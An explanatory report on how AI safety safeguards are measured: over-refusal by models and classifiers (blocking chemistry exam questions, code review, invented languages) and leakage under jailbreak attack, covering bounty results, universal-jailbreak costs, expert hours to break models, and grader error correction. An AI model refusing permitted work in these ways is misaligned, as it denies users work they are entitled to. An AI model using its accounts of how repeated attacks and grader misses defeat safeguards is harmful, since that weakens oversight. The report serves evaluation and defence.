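On Claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, Opus 5 refused about five times as many legitimate requests as it did on the API. It gave harmful help in response to 1.5% of harmful requests, compared with 3.7% on the API. The comparison isn't exact, because the API figures include runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off and the Claude.ai figures don't. Still, customers can see different refusal rates when they use the same model through different products.

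All of these rates are very low, but Anthropic measured them without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as the probes that check conversations as they happen. The 0.47% for Opus 5 therefore excludes cases where a filter blocks a chemist's request before the model can finish answering it. A buyer who wants to know how often users will be interrupted needs a figure for the complete system, like the 4.7% that SecureBio found for GPT-6 Astra in biology.

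The developer also decides which requests count as legitimate. Opus 5's cyber filters let users look for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, which contain only machine instructions. Anthropic's reason is that attackers often lack the source code and defenders usually have it. It acknowledges that this also blocks some people who have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program. A security researcher checking a hospital device whose manufacturer won't share the code would consider this a false refusal, even though the filter correctly applied Anthropic's policy.

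Anthropic made a similar choice in the 2025 classifiers, instructing the input classifier to flag any conversation in which a user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. Attackers can use such codes to hide a request, but the rule also applies to a hobbyist who wants to practise an invented language. A test set that follows the developer's policy will count these blocks as correct, so the measured false refusal rate can be zero even for users whom the filter blocks every time.

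Anthropic's test for security work shows how much the labels matter. The company had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of real traffic on cyber topics. Opus 5's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did. This helps people who patch known flaws or respond to break-ins, but dual-use work would not count as purely defensive, so the result does not show how often the filters block it.

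### Live traffic

Auditors who use real traffic don't have to invent realistic requests, but the traffic comes without labels showing which requests are legitimate. Anthropic has published several figures from real traffic for its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

| System | Published figure | What Anthropic counted |
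|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | about 44% | share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Chemical weapons version (2025) | 0.38 points | rise in refusals over the unguarded model |
| Production version (January 2026) | 0.05% | share of queries flagged |

The prototype was very hard to bypass, but few customers would have tolerated it. For the chemical weapons version, Anthropic widened the list of harmless content in the training data and recalibrated the thresholds. It limited the rise in refusals to 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of AI chats, and to 5 points on OR-Bench. The researchers then ran the classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 points, equivalent to 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, this rise was not statistically significant,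 so the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Anthropic tested the production version in a shadow deployment, in which the filter scores live traffic but blocks nothing. This shows the operator how often the filter would have intervened. The trial, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

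The 0.05% figure is a flag rate, not a false refusal rate, because some of the flagged queries may have been real requests for help with weapons. At that rate, the system would flag 500 of every million queries, and if 400 of those were harmful, the other 100 would be false refusals. We can't tell how many were harmful without reviewing the flags, but even if none were, false refusals would make up only 0.05% of the traffic.

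The limit is useful because it requires no judgement about any individual query. It covers only the classifier, though, and the model's own refusals are additional. A low flag rate is also not evidence of good detection, since a filter that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares two refusal rates that measure different things, its own 0.05% and the earlier 0.38%, so the apparent reduction of almost 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The 0.38 percentage points are refusals added to the model's own, while the 0.05% includes flags on queries that the model would have refused anyway, which makes the newer system look worse than it is. However, Anthropic counted conversations in 2025 and queries in the later trial, which makes the newer system look better, because a conversation with ten queries can be flagged at any of the ten. The 2025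 classifiers also covered only chemical weapons, whereas the later ones cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too.

The same paper offers a better comparison elsewhere, in a list of production refusal rates for four generations of the system. The older design, with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, refused 0.073% of queries, while the production version refused 0.050%, about a third fewer. An intermediate design refused only 0.036%, but the production version uses less computation and is more resistant to attack.

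### Who gets refused

A weapons filter almost certainly flags some users more often than others, since people asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet will rarely trigger it. An overall flag rate of 0.05%, which would be barely noticeable if the flags were spread evenly, could therefore be much higher for some users. At that rate, a million queries produce 500 flags. If 1% of the queries concern chemistry and all 500 flags fall on those 10,000, chemists would have one query in 20 blocked.

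Anthropic's tests of the chemical weapons classifiers found this kind of concentration. On 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Some of those blocks may have been correct, because the model that selected the queries was told to look for chemistry but not to screen out harmful queries. Exam questions are more clearly harmless. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

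The people most affected were therefore those asking the most advanced questions, who may also have the most to gain from a capable model. Anthropic thinks the classifiers weren't good enough at chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which supports that explanation. But the shift to filters that use less compute could increase these mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the low-compute probe flagged benign scientific requests more often, and this would not show up in the paper's main comparison of filters, which holds refusals at 0.1% of general conversations.

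Medicine has the same problem, as the earlier comparison of filters on licensing exam questions showed, but false refusals can also cluster in less expected areas, such as mathematics and code review. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems. With every filter at its strictest setting, the platforms blocked 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts at the input. On the platform with the highest rate, 95 of the 131 blocked prompts were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code. All seven prompts blocked by the other two platforms were also requests to review code.

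The filters that checked the model's answers made far fewer errors. Over the same 1,000 prompts, they wrongly blocked two answers on one platform and none on the others. Li and Zhan (2026) argue in *Safe Responses Matter* that judging a request without considering the likely answer is the root cause of excessive refusals in models that handle images and text. Unit 42's result fits this argument, but Llama 2 refused many of the safe prompts in XSTest with no separate filter in front of it, so models can also learn oversensitivity in training.

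The published averages are also of little help in comparing refusal rates across languages. Every prompt in XSTest is a single English sentence. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but its card combines them into one rate. If each language had an equal share of the prompts, the 0.47% on Claude.ai could mean that every language had the same rate, or that one had a rate of 3.3% and the other six had no refusals. A Hindi speaker can't tell from the card which is closer to the truth, and a speaker of a regional dialect has even less information. Anthropic could resolve this for the seven languages by publishing a separate rate for each.

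### Refusals that nobody counts

Counting only outright refusals gives too low a figure, even with a well-chosen set of requests. Röttger and colleagues recorded partial refusals separately, such as a response that calls killing time at an airport unsafe but then suggests ways to pass the time. Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and partially refused another 21.6%. On figures of speech, it refused only 12% outright but 68% in part, so a tester who counted only full refusals would have thought it handled them fairly well.

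Partial refusals vary greatly in how much they affect the user. A pointless warning before a complete answer wastes a few seconds, but an answer that omits the dose or the crucial line of code may be useless. XSTest doesn't measure this loss, because it counts any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if the answer is wrong. Anthropic's rate for Opus 5 is the share of harmless requests with which the model "declined to engage", so it probably doesn't include vague or incomplete answers either. A tester would have to compare each answer with one from the same model without safeguards to find what is missing.

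A system can also avoid a visible refusal by sending a suspicious request to a weaker model. This could be a reasonable compromise for a borderline question, since the user at least gets something. She may think the answer came from the best model, though, unless the operator tells her about the switch so she can decide whether the answer is good enough for her purpose. Rerouting can also lower the false refusal rate without making the service more useful, because the operator's records will show the request as answered. An operator that reroutes requests should therefore report how many it reroutes, separately from the ones it blocks.

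How users react to refusals also distorts the figures. One user may rephrase a blocked request three times and add three more refusals to the count. Another may switch to a competitor, which removes all her future requests from the data. Suppose that half of the chemists in the example above leave because of the blocks. The filter now flags about 250 of the remaining 995,000 queries, so its flag rate has fallen from 0.05% to 0.025%. The operator might report this as progress, although the filter hasn't changed and still blocks one in 20 queries from the chemists who stayed.

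A shadow deployment avoids this effect for the filter being tested, because the filter doesn't block any requests and so can't cause users to leave. But the data still excludes people who left because of an earlier filter. To estimate how many left, an operator would have to track individual accounts after a refusal and compare them with similar accounts that had none.

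## How much gets through when someone is trying?

The leakage rate depends on who is sending the requests, even more than the false refusal rate does. Most people who get a refusal give up or rephrase the question once or twice. Someone set on building a weapon can study the refusal, change the request and keep trying for days. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement of its constitutional classifiers reports that they cut the success rate of 10,000 attack prompts prepared in advance from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system guarded by the same technique, and these attackers could adapt as they went. The system held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

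### Why a fixed list is not enough

The 4.4% is an attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that obtain harmful output. It averages over the whole list, so the roughly 9,560 prompts that failed keep it low. But an attacker loses almost nothing when a prompt fails, and once she finds one of the 440 that work, she can use it again.

Testing with a fixed list of prompts also doesn't show how attackers would adapt to the system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic tried a new probe on about 7,000 exchanges recorded from human red-teamers, and the best version let through about 1.4% of the attacks. The red-teamers weren't working against the probe, so the result doesn't show what they would have achieved with a few days to study it. Anthropic warns in the paper that developers who rely only on such tests can end up tuning their filters to the test cases.

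Fixed lists are still good for comparing models, because every model gets the same prompts. Scale AI's *Fortress* has 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts, each paired with a harmless one to reveal needless refusals. Lists also help a developer check that old weaknesses haven't returned, which is why OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra.

In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better training, so the figure probably describes the model's own refusals and leaves out the classifiers around it. If the tests include attacks first discovered on Sol, the comparison favours Astra. The result also doesn't show how long Astra would keep refusing someone who reads its refusals and writes new attacks in response.

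### What retrying does to a small rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts and an attacker tries 1,000 times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. After 5,000 tries it is over 99%. The filter will therefore probably fail against anyone who can spend an afternoon running automated attempts.

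Some testers report success rates over several attempts. Gray Swan's results for planted instructions, which range from 2.3% to 94.3%, are the rates at which attackers succeeded within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If the attacks were independent, 94.3% within 15 would mean about 17% per attack, and 2.3% would mean about 0.16%. These figures therefore can't be compared directly with another company's rate per attempt.

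However, attempts are almost never independent. For example, a collection of 1,000 attack prompts might contain one that always works on a certain system and 999 that never do. The average success rate is 0.1%. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success. If she instead picks at random before each attempt, with repeats allowed, her chance is the 63% from the formula. If she works through the collection in order, she is certain to succeed. The average rate is the same in each case, so we can't predict from it alone what a persistent attacker will achieve.

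Real attempts often resemble one another, so when one fails, similar ones probably will too, and the formula overstates the danger. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models by the nonprofit FAR.AI, corrects for this in one of its estimates of what an attack costs. Ten working attacks that are all minor variations on one technique count as roughly one discovery.

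The formula can also understate the danger, because attackers learn which attempts are most likely to work. Of 1,000 attacks that FAR.AI's software assembled at random from known components, 6.3% worked reliably on the model Grok 4.5. An experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from the same components, and 77% of those worked reliably, so no single value of p could describe both sets. Gray Swan has also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

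The defender can act between attempts too, by banning an account or updating a filter. Anthropic did neither to protect its classifiers during the public challenge, which made the attackers' work easier. Anthropic also gave them an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out whether they work.

### Four units of robustness

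Researchers use at least four units to express how well a system resists attack, and each answers a different question.

| Unit | Question it answers | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate per prompt | How often do these particular attacks work? | 4.4% of 10,000 prompts |
| Serious failures per thousand red-team queries | How much probing by these testers does it take to find a serious failure? | 0.005 |
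| Expert hours to the first universal jailbreak | How long does the system hold out against a skilled person? | over 7 hours |
| Money to find a universal jailbreak | What would a search with these tools cost? | $58 |

A developer choosing between two versions of a filter can learn a lot from the first unit because it is easy to measure and repeat. The third or fourth would be more useful to a government worried about a single capable attacker. The examples come from different systems and testers, so their results can't be converted from one unit to another.

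### Anthropic's bounty programmes

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts, from programmes that pay outsiders to break its classifiers. In the first, before the public challenge, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

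*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports on four later systems. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to find one method that would get all of them answered. To grade the answers, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer each question. Language models turned those answers into a rubric, a list of criteria covering the key details a harmful answer would contain, and checked each participant's answer against it. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the unguarded model's answer.

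Anthropic calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of the eight questions answered to this standard. The last column below counts only the attacks that got all eight answered.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Attacks that got all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
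| Exchange classifier (reads the answer together with the request) | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

Anthropic prefers to measure vulnerabilities per thousand queries because the systems received very different amounts of testing. The rate fell from 0.0187 for the last generation to 0.0051 for the production system. The improvement is probably real, but the production system's rate is based on a single discovered vulnerability. A second would have raised the rate to about 0.0101, slightly worse than the rates of the two systems before it.

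The zero for the two-stage system covers only what participants in the bounty programme achieved. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't say whether the same experts tried the production system, so the zero for that system could have the same weakness.

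Anthropic also changed the programme before it tested the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their rubrics, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped the attackers or made them try harder. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that got fewer questions answered, which might have discouraged people from submitting an attack that worked on only six questions. These changes don't affect the comparison between the first two systems. Those systems guarded different Claude models, but Anthropic thinks this made little difference because robustness depends mostly on the classifiers.

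Queries are also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic estimates that participants spent 1,736 hours on the production system, or about 114 queries an hour. Many of these queries were probably automated or only slightly different from one another. A participant who sends thousands of near-identical queries lowers the vulnerability rate without testing the system much more thoroughly. Anthropic excludes users whose queries its classifiers rarely blocked, since some may have joined for free access to the model. This removes ordinary use from the count, but not repetitive attacks.

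### Hours of expert work

The person who found the production system's one vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it. Including everyone who failed, participants spent 1,736 hours for that one vulnerability, almost 60 times as many. Averaging only successful attackers' times therefore makes a system look easier to break than most participants found it. But a real attacker as talented as the winner might need only 30 hours.

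The total hours also depend on whom the developer counts. For the 2025 public challenge, Anthropic attributes about 3,700 hours to the 339 participants who got past at least one question, and over 10,000 hours to all 13,960 people who tried.

The AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to break a system's safeguards, so it can compare systems using a more consistent team. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart and finds that the second took about 40 times as much expert effort to break on biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Xander Davies of the institute says the first model took about 10 minutes and the second over seven hours. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

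The jailbreak took only 10 minutes because the testers already knew of a public attack that worked. The time needed to jailbreak a system therefore depends partly on what other people have published, and it can fall overnight even if the system doesn't change. This measure also doesn't account for the testers' experience. Davies's team had been doing this work for two years, and he calls time a "pretty rough metric".

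A single figure for how long it takes to break a model's safeguards can also hide large differences between subjects. On one model, the institute needed about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have concentrated on protecting a few dangerous subjects, so a model can be well defended against questions about pathogens even though anyone with a little practice can get its help with other harmful requests. Times also varied between providers' latest models, from about 30 minutes to five hours.

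These figures are from 2025, and both attackers and defenders have had time to improve since. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences get better, so an hour of expert work may achieve more in a later test than in an earlier one. An increase in the time needed to break the safeguards is therefore stronger evidence of progress than it looks, and the safeguards may have improved even if the time stays the same. The institute also cautions that its tests measure whether a model complies, and that a compliant answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

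### The price of a search

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026 with a proposed minimum standard, measures robustness in dollars. Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through the companies' APIs. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

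Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have been very expensive, so the researchers tested them in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. If it succeeded on at least half of them, they tried it on another 24, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one subject.

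| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is what FAR.AI spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It doesn't include the work of building the software that assembled the attacks, so someone starting without it would pay more. The cost also depends on the developer's prices, so if SpaceXAI halved its price per query, Grok would appear half as robust even though its safeguards hadn't changed.

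FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol, so it calculated the $14,000 figure for them from its failed attempts. It took the highest success rate that was still plausible after so many failures and worked out what a search would cost at that rate. If it had stopped after half as many attempts, the figure would have been about half as large. The result shows that both models are much harder to break with FAR.AI's tools than Grok or Gemini, but not that $14,000 would be enough to break them or that the two are equally strong.

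The technical report does not support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested. An attack only had to reach the cut-off in one subject to count towards the $58 figure, and no attack on Grok 4.5 reached it in biology.

The test's largest limit, which FAR.AI acknowledges, is that it left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. These are more expensive to run, and Timm and colleagues note that they can be particularly effective on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol therefore also come from a fixed list of attacks, though a much larger and more varied one than most. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately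 not the hardest possible. The test also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models. The July edition predates Astra, so it offers no outside check on OpenAI's 91.5% figure.

### Changing the definition of success

The choice of what counts as a successful attack can reverse a comparison, so a developer could honestly announce either of two systems as the more robust. In Anthropic's tests, participants found two high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier and five in the two-stage system, though the rates per thousand queries were practically equal. Finding a vulnerability took 33 hours on average in the two-stage system and longer in the exchange classifier. But the two-stage system did better if only attacks that got all eight questions answered count, since it had none and the exchange classifier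 had one.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol look even harder to reconcile. It failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak requests, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. This is probably partly because FAR.AI tested Sol with the provider's other safeguards in place. The cut-off also matters, because FAR.AI's count excludes an attack that works on 41% of requests, or even 70%. Such an attack may be enough for someone who needs one answer, but it would frustrate someone who needs help with every step of a long project.

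Timm and colleagues tested how much their own conclusions depended on such choices. The models stayed in the same order at every setting, including cut-offs from 60% to 90%, but the order of the subjects changed. By the simple average, cyberattacks were Grok's weakest subject, at $24 per universal jailbreak. The researchers then corrected for near-duplicates and estimated the cost for an attacker who tests each attack briefly, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and needs only one that works. By this estimate, cyberattacks were the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok had failed, at $206, and chemical weapons were the cheapest, at $102. What SpaceXAI should fix first therefore depends on which measure it uses.

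A strict cut-off also makes the grader's mistakes more important. People who checked a sample of the results found FAR.AI's automatic grader had missed a third of the successful attacks in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score only 67% and fall short of the cut-off. The misses can't be that evenly spread, since ten attacks on an earlier model, Grok 4.3, qualified in biology. Still, some of the zeros in biology may be due to the grader rather than the safeguards.

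These counts treat every success as equally serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale that would rate each jailbreak separately, with a focus on cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (November 2026), the scale gives scores from zero to three for how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first score, which matters most, is three if the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards, and zero if the attacker could do as well with existing tools.

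Those existing tools include other AI models with weaker safeguards. A jailbreak of one developer's model could therefore get a lower rating because a competitor's model gives the same help more readily, and FAR.AI's results suggest this could happen often. The rating would be a reasonable estimate of the added danger but a poor measure of the developer's own safety layer. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

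## How certain can the figures be?

A leakage rate can be wrong because the grader misjudged which outputs were harmful, or because of which requests the testers happened to try. Trying more requests doesn't correct the rate if the grader misses most of the harmful answers, and a hundred requests are too few to learn much about rare failures, even with a perfect grader.

### Disagreement over what is harmful

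Suppose a user asks how to steal payment card data and the model explains how to protect it instead. A grader could call this a refusal, because the model didn't help with the theft, or an evasion, because it didn't decline. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had to settle this question after a grader had already labelled 900 responses to attack prompts. Counting such answers as evasions raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. Together with two other labelling decisions, this raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7% for the same responses. The share labelled as full compliance barely moved, from 21.8% to 22.0%, so counting only full compliance would have given a much more stable figure.

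The wording of a policy can change the results. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four model graders that score the safety of AI agents. Cosmetic rewording of the policy changed their scores about as much as real changes in what it allowed.

Human labellers disagree as well. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. When Timm and colleagues had two people label the same jailbreak attempts for FAR.AI's leaderboard, kappa was 0.80. Bin Safi's human labellers reached 0.80 on one set of responses and 0.70 on another. These values are respectable, but the labelled sets include many easy cases, such as plain refusals. When Bin Safi's main model grader labelled a response evasive, people agreed with that label less than half the time.

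A majority vote hides these disagreements. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single final label doesn't show whether the case was ambiguous or one labeller was biased. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate "disputed" label in its Chinese safety benchmark. With such a label, a tester can report a leakage rate as a range, counting all disputed answers as safe for the low end and as harmful for the high end.

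### Eight graders, one set of answers

Most large tests use model graders because people are too slow and expensive. Bin Safi gave eight model graders the same 900 responses and the same written rubric. Five of the results show how much the graders differed.

| Grader | Responses labelled as compliance | Responses labelled as anything but refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 61.4% |
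| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 61.2% |

A developer could therefore report an attack success rate of 1% or 25% for the same model and attacks. The three smallest graders caused most of the spread. They labelled many harmful answers as evasive, probably because they responded to surface features such as disclaimers and missed the harmful detail. Without those three, the highest compliance rate was still about twice the lowest, which is a large difference for a buyer comparing two vendors that use different graders.

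High agreement with a better grader is weak evidence that a grader is reliable. On responses from a second model, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with Bin Safi's reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78.0% of the time. But it labelled none of the 900 responses as compliance, while the reference grader labelled 128 that way. The reference grader labelled 71.6% of the responses as refusals, so a program that always answered "refusal" would have agreed with it 71.6% of the time. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often the grader used each label, which takes no extra work and would have exposed this problem immediately.

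Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested seven graders on answers to disguised Chinese requests, and none had both the highest catch rate and the lowest false positive rate. Two of the disguises lowered the catch rate of all seven, so a vote among them would probably have missed many of the same answers.

A grader's verdicts can also be inconsistent. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) sent the same grader the same prompt twice, with its randomness setting at zero, and compared 6,474 such pairs. In 4.7% of the pairs, the two verdicts differed on whether the attack had succeeded. They therefore took the majority of five verdicts on each response. This reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

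### When the grader declines to judge

A model used as a grader may refuse to judge a harmful answer because it was itself trained to refuse harmful content. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, only 3% of the total, but these refusals were concentrated where attacks had succeeded. A second grader from another developer judged all 240 and found 167 of them harmful.

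An automated test could easily treat a missing verdict as "no harm found". Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that this would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points per defence. For the model with no defence, the rate would have been 66% instead of 74%. The exception was the guard classifier, the strongest defence, which blocked nearly every attack before the grader received a response. The error would therefore have made the weaker defences look better than they were.

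The researchers also report a range for each defence, calculated by counting every missing verdict as harmless and then every one as harmful. For the undefended model, the range was 66% to 75%. Any tester can publish such a range without a second grader, and a wide range is a sign that the grader declined too often.

The second grader was also fallible. One of the researchers labelled 197 of the disputed responses without knowing its verdicts and agreed with it on 77%. In a larger sample of mostly difficult responses, the same researcher counted 494 successful attacks, compared with the graders' 402. Only one person did this labelling, but the result suggests that the published success rates are too low.

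### Correcting for known error rates

If a tester knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, the rate can be corrected. The grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it calls harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it calls harmless. The observed rate includes the harmful outputs it recognised and the harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

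Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

Suppose a tester sends 10,000 harmful requests to a system and the grader flags 200 of the outputs as harmful, for an observed leakage rate of 2%. The grader correctly flags 90% of harmful outputs (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). The corrected leakage rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.89, or about 1.1%, which means about 112 outputs were harmful. The grader flagged about 101 of those and wrongly flagged about 99 of the 9,888 harmless outputs, so nearly half of the apparent leaks were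 false positives.

The same grader would understate a high leakage rate, because it would have more harmful outputs to miss and fewer harmless ones to flag wrongly. Lee and colleagues give the true rate at which these errors cancel, which is about 9% in this example. An uncorrected comparison therefore makes good and bad safety layers look more alike than they are.

This may partly explain why studies disagree about the direction of the error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked model graders against 6,442 human-verified labels and found that they considerably overstated the success of attacks. FAR.AI's grader mostly erred the other way, missing 23.6% of successful attacks in a validation sample and wrongly flagging 2.3% of failed ones. FAR.AI's cut-off for a universal jailbreak is an attack that appears to work on 75% of requests. At those error rates, an attack right at the cut-off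 would really have worked on about 98%. The leaderboard's count of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably too low.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator in the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the grader distinguishes harmful outputs from harmless ones. It is 0.89 in the example and would be zero for a grader that flipped a coin. Such a grader would report 50% leakage for every system, and no formula could recover the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the grader must at least do better than random guessing. The closer the denominator is to zero, the more any error in the estimated rates affects the result.

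The correction is also unreliable when leakage is low, even with a good grader. If the observed rate is below the grader's false positive rate (2.3% for FAR.AI's grader), the corrected rate is negative. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at zero, which removes the impossible values but adds no information about the true rate.

A tester also has to estimate the grader's specificity from outputs that people have labelled. If the grader in the example wrongly flagged one of 100 harmless outputs, its estimated specificity would be 99%, but its true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.03% to 5.4%. The observed leakage was 2%, so all of it could be grader error. Estimating a 1% false positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 labelled harmless outputs. It would be far less work for people to check the 200 outputs that the grader flagged, then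 label a random sample of the others to estimate how many harmful outputs it missed.

The measured error rates also depend on how the tester chooses which outputs to label. In the example, a tester might label a balanced sample of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged outputs. The flagged outputs would include 99 harmless ones, and the unflagged outputs would probably include no harmful ones. The grader's sensitivity would then appear to be 100% and its specificity 67%, and the formula would give a negative leakage rate. The tester can avoid this by weighting each group by its share of all outputs. FAR.AI balanced 400 of its 600 validation examples by the grader's verdict, so its two error rates may not hold for the full set of results, and the 98% above is only a rough figure.

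Testers can measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for every model if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an output is truly harmful. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this shortcut with graders that marked two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one biology case, the correction based on shared error rates favoured the wrong model, and its confidence interval made the result look reliable.

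The same problem can arise in safety tests. FAR.AI's grader missed 11.4% of successful attacks in cybersecurity and a third of those in biology. If attacks really succeeded 80% of the time in both subjects, the measured rates would be about 54% in biology and 71% in cybersecurity. Correcting both figures with the same pair of error rates would not remove this false difference. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately on each model before comparing models, and safety testers should probably do the same for each subject.

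### How many clean tests are enough?

Even if the grader makes no mistakes, a test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. As with repeated attacks, if each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

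Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because at any higher rate a clean result would have less than a 5% chance.

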